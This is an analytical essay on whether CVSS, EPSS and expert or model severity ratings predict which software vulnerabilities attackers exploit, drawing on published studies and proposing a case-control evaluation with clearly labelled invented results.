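The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. It covers nearly every published CVE, and its estimates change daily. Empirical Security, which helps run EPSS, released the fifth version in June 2026. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scores 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

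EPSS isn't fully independent of the raters. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that its inputs include CVSS metrics and words from the flaw's description. A severity rating may therefore match EPSS partly because EPSS has used someone's severity rating. EPSS also doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or what defenses a company has. It makes more sense to compare EPSS with CVSS by checking both against later attacks than to assume EPSS is correct.

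EPSS scores can also change quickly. CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list in March 2026. *FORGE* (2026) cites research showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws join the KEV list. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* gives the sensible rule that evidence of exploitation overrides the prediction.

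Rankings for severity, likelihood and urgency overlap little. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarizes a comparison of CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's exploitability index on 600 Microsoft flaws. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Four unrelated rankings would share about 0.5 flaws on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance would produce.

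### Does a high CVSS score predict attacks?

Many practitioners expect it to, as Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes.

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) ran an early test of severity ratings with the case-control method that medical researchers had used to link smoking to lung cancer. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had recorded in real attacks. The researchers drew samples from three other collections, matched them to the cases by type of damage, and checked how often high-scoring and low-scoring flaws had been exploited. They used CVSS version 2 scores and counted 6 or above as a warning.

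| Where the flaws came from | Exploited, score 6 or above | Exploited, score below 6 | Added risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Public database of sample attacks | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Attack kits sold to criminals | 81.7% | 20% | 61.7 |

In the NVD sample, the warning flagged about 92% of the exploited flaws, but also about 76% of the others. Allodi and Massacci concluded that patching by CVSS score alone reduces risk very little. That is fair if patching is expensive, but the score did carry some information about attacks, since 5% of the flagged flaws were exploited, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

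The matching may have made CVSS look worse than it is. The score depends partly on the type of damage, so comparing flaws with similar damage removes part of what the score measures. In the unmatched data, Symantec had recorded attacks on about 9% of flaws scoring 9 or above and about 1.3% of those scoring below 6.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. In March 2025, Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared two strategies on about 239,000 CVEs, using the attacks recorded over the following 30 days.

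| Strategy | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that addressed an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS, set to similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

Picking half of the flaws at random would have covered half of the exploited ones, so CVSS did better than chance but far worse than EPSS. These figures come from people who develop EPSS and had access to attack data that outsiders can't check.

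In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent test with public data. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after its publication, selected the top 5% under each scoring system, and counted how many of those flaws entered the KEV list in the next 180 days.

| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
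| Picked by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later listed as exploited | 40 | 11 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by neither | 21 | 6 |

EPSS was clearly better for 2025, but the 2026 result is too close to call. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at a CVSS score of exactly 9.8 for 1,678 places on the list, so a tie-breaking rule decided most of the list. With other choices among the tied flaws, the CVSS list could have included anywhere from 3 to 9 of the 40 exploited flaws in 2025, and from 1 to 5 of the 11 in 2026.

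The test also leaves out the flaws that attackers used soonest. In the 2025 group, 92 flaws were on the KEV list by day 30, and 40 joined later. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test using scores from day 7, CVSS found 14 of 60 flaws and EPSS found 23.

The results also depend on who assigned the scores. Most came from vendors and other organizations outside the NVD. When the researchers disregarded those, the remaining CVSS scores identified only 1 exploited flaw in the 2025 group and none in the 2026 group. An evaluator who tests whether CVSS scores predict attacks is therefore also testing the particular mix of raters who assigned them.

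Predicting attacks from severity may get harder as the number of CVEs grows. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a sharp rise in published flaws, while the number with confirmed or likely exploitation has stayed largely flat. If that continues, a smaller share of the flaws rated "critical" will be attacked, even if raters apply the same rules in the same way.

### Attackers have their own reasons

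A defender of CVSS can object to this evidence by saying the score was never meant to predict which flaws attackers will use. Attackers want flaws in popular software, so a critical flaw in a program with 50 users may never be worth attacking. They also have little reason to use a difficult flaw when the same program has an easier one.

Severity seems to affect attackers' choices, at least when an attack takes some effort. Among the medium-difficulty flaws that Symantec had seen in attacks, about 84% were high-impact, compared with about 25% of the medium-difficulty flaws in the NVD. For easy flaws, the difference was much smaller (32% and 18%). Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers do extra work only if the payoff is large. Their data come from antivirus products, which tend to miss attacks aimed at a single organization, so the data represent mass-market crime better than espionage.

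I'd expect a fairer test to compare flaws in the same product and from the same period, because popularity then affects both.

 

### Patching hides the outcome

Records of successful attacks can make accurate severity ratings look wrong, because defenders use the ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose that, without any patches, attackers would exploit 20 of 100 critical flaws and 10 of 100 medium ones. If companies patch 80% of the critical flaws in time but only 10% of the medium ones, attackers succeed with 4 critical flaws and 9 medium ones. Someone looking only at successful attacks would conclude that medium flaws are more dangerous.

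An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, or by comparing only systems that were still unpatched. Testing the old version in a laboratory avoids the problem entirely, but it shows only what is possible, not what attackers would have done.

### Where experts and incident records part

Incident records have biases of their own, as the OWASP study of risks in language-model applications shows. Lambros and Wilson found only weak agreement between the practitioners' ranking of 20 risks and a ranking based on incident records. The table gives the five largest mismatches, with 90% intervals for the incident ranks.

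| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning a model's long-term memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the tools a model uses | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of AI as a weapon | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

The experts may still be right about prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers actively defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. Memory poisoning and attacks through tools are new, so the public record may not yet show how often they occur. For such threats, a low incident count is a poor reason to lower a rating.

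Misinformation, by contrast, ranks high largely because of a database of AI harms that includes many deepfakes. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, as use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that gets past a safety filter by using video, so the ranking depends on which label the classifier assigns. Experts may also have ranked misinformation low because it often involves no security flaw.

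The word "incident" is misleading because about 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability can be recorded without any attack. Counting these records partly measures where researchers have looked, and it gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disaster.

The study still depended on human judgment. Language models sorted the records into risks, and for one category only 13% of the labels reviewers checked were right. A single reviewer, one of the study's authors, labeled the 1,200 records used as the answer key and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. Lambros and Wilson sensibly gave the incident data only a quarter of the weight in their combined ranking.

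Financial losses would measure harm more directly than counts do, but they are seldom public. Losses from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital currency, are an exception. Cheng and colleagues had models attack copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited, and valued the simulated thefts at the exchange rates on the day of each real attack. Mythos Preview's simulated thefts totaled about $35 million. Anyone can recompute such a figure, but it depends on both the flaw and how much money the contract held that day.

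### Combining the evidence on one sample

Defenders already combine several kinds of evidence to decide what to patch. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), for example, selects flaws that are on the KEV list or have a high enough EPSS score, then uses CVSS to narrow the selection. An evaluator checking a model's ratings needs a different design because exploited flaws are rare. If one flaw in a thousand is listed, a random sample of 200 would probably contain none.

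The case-control method solves this. The evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 100 flaws that joined an exploitation list after the model's training data ended, and 100 unlisted flaws from the same products and months.
2. Give the model and a panel of experts the same information, all of it from before the first reported attack, and have them rate the flaws separately.
3. Have testers who haven't seen the ratings attack the original, unpatched versions and record what access they needed and what damage they could do.
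4. Add any known losses, and keep the EPSS scores from the day of the rating for comparison.

Finding 100 flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list could take most of a year. In the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, 132 flaws were added to the list within the periods they covered.

The table shows invented results for such a sample.

| Who rated the flaw high or critical | Flaws | Testers caused serious damage | Attackers used it |
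|---|---|---|---|
| Model and experts | 100 | 70 (70%) | 62 (62%) |
| Model only | 40 | 8 (20%) | 12 (30%) |
| Experts only | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |
| Neither | 40 | 6 (15%) | 14 (35%) |

The model and the experts agree on 140 of the 200 flaws, or 70%, but that doesn't show who is right about the other 60. The tests and the attack records both suggest that the experts are more often right. The flaws that only the experts rated high look like those that both rated high, and the flaws that only the model rated high look much like those that neither did. If the figures for those two rows were swapped, agreement would still be 70%, but the model would be better than the experts grading it.

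In the last row, attackers used 14 flaws that neither the model nor the experts rated high, but testers caused serious damage with only 6 of the 40. Some of the 14 are probably easy to exploit but do limited damage, in which case the low severity ratings were right, but the company should still have patched the flaws quickly. The testers may have failed to exploit others fully. Reading the reports of the real attacks would help distinguish the two groups.

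The evaluator chose half of the flaws in this sample because they had been exploited, so the percentages in the last column would not hold for a normal queue. Among ordinary CVEs, attackers would exploit far fewer than 62% of the flaws that everyone rates high.
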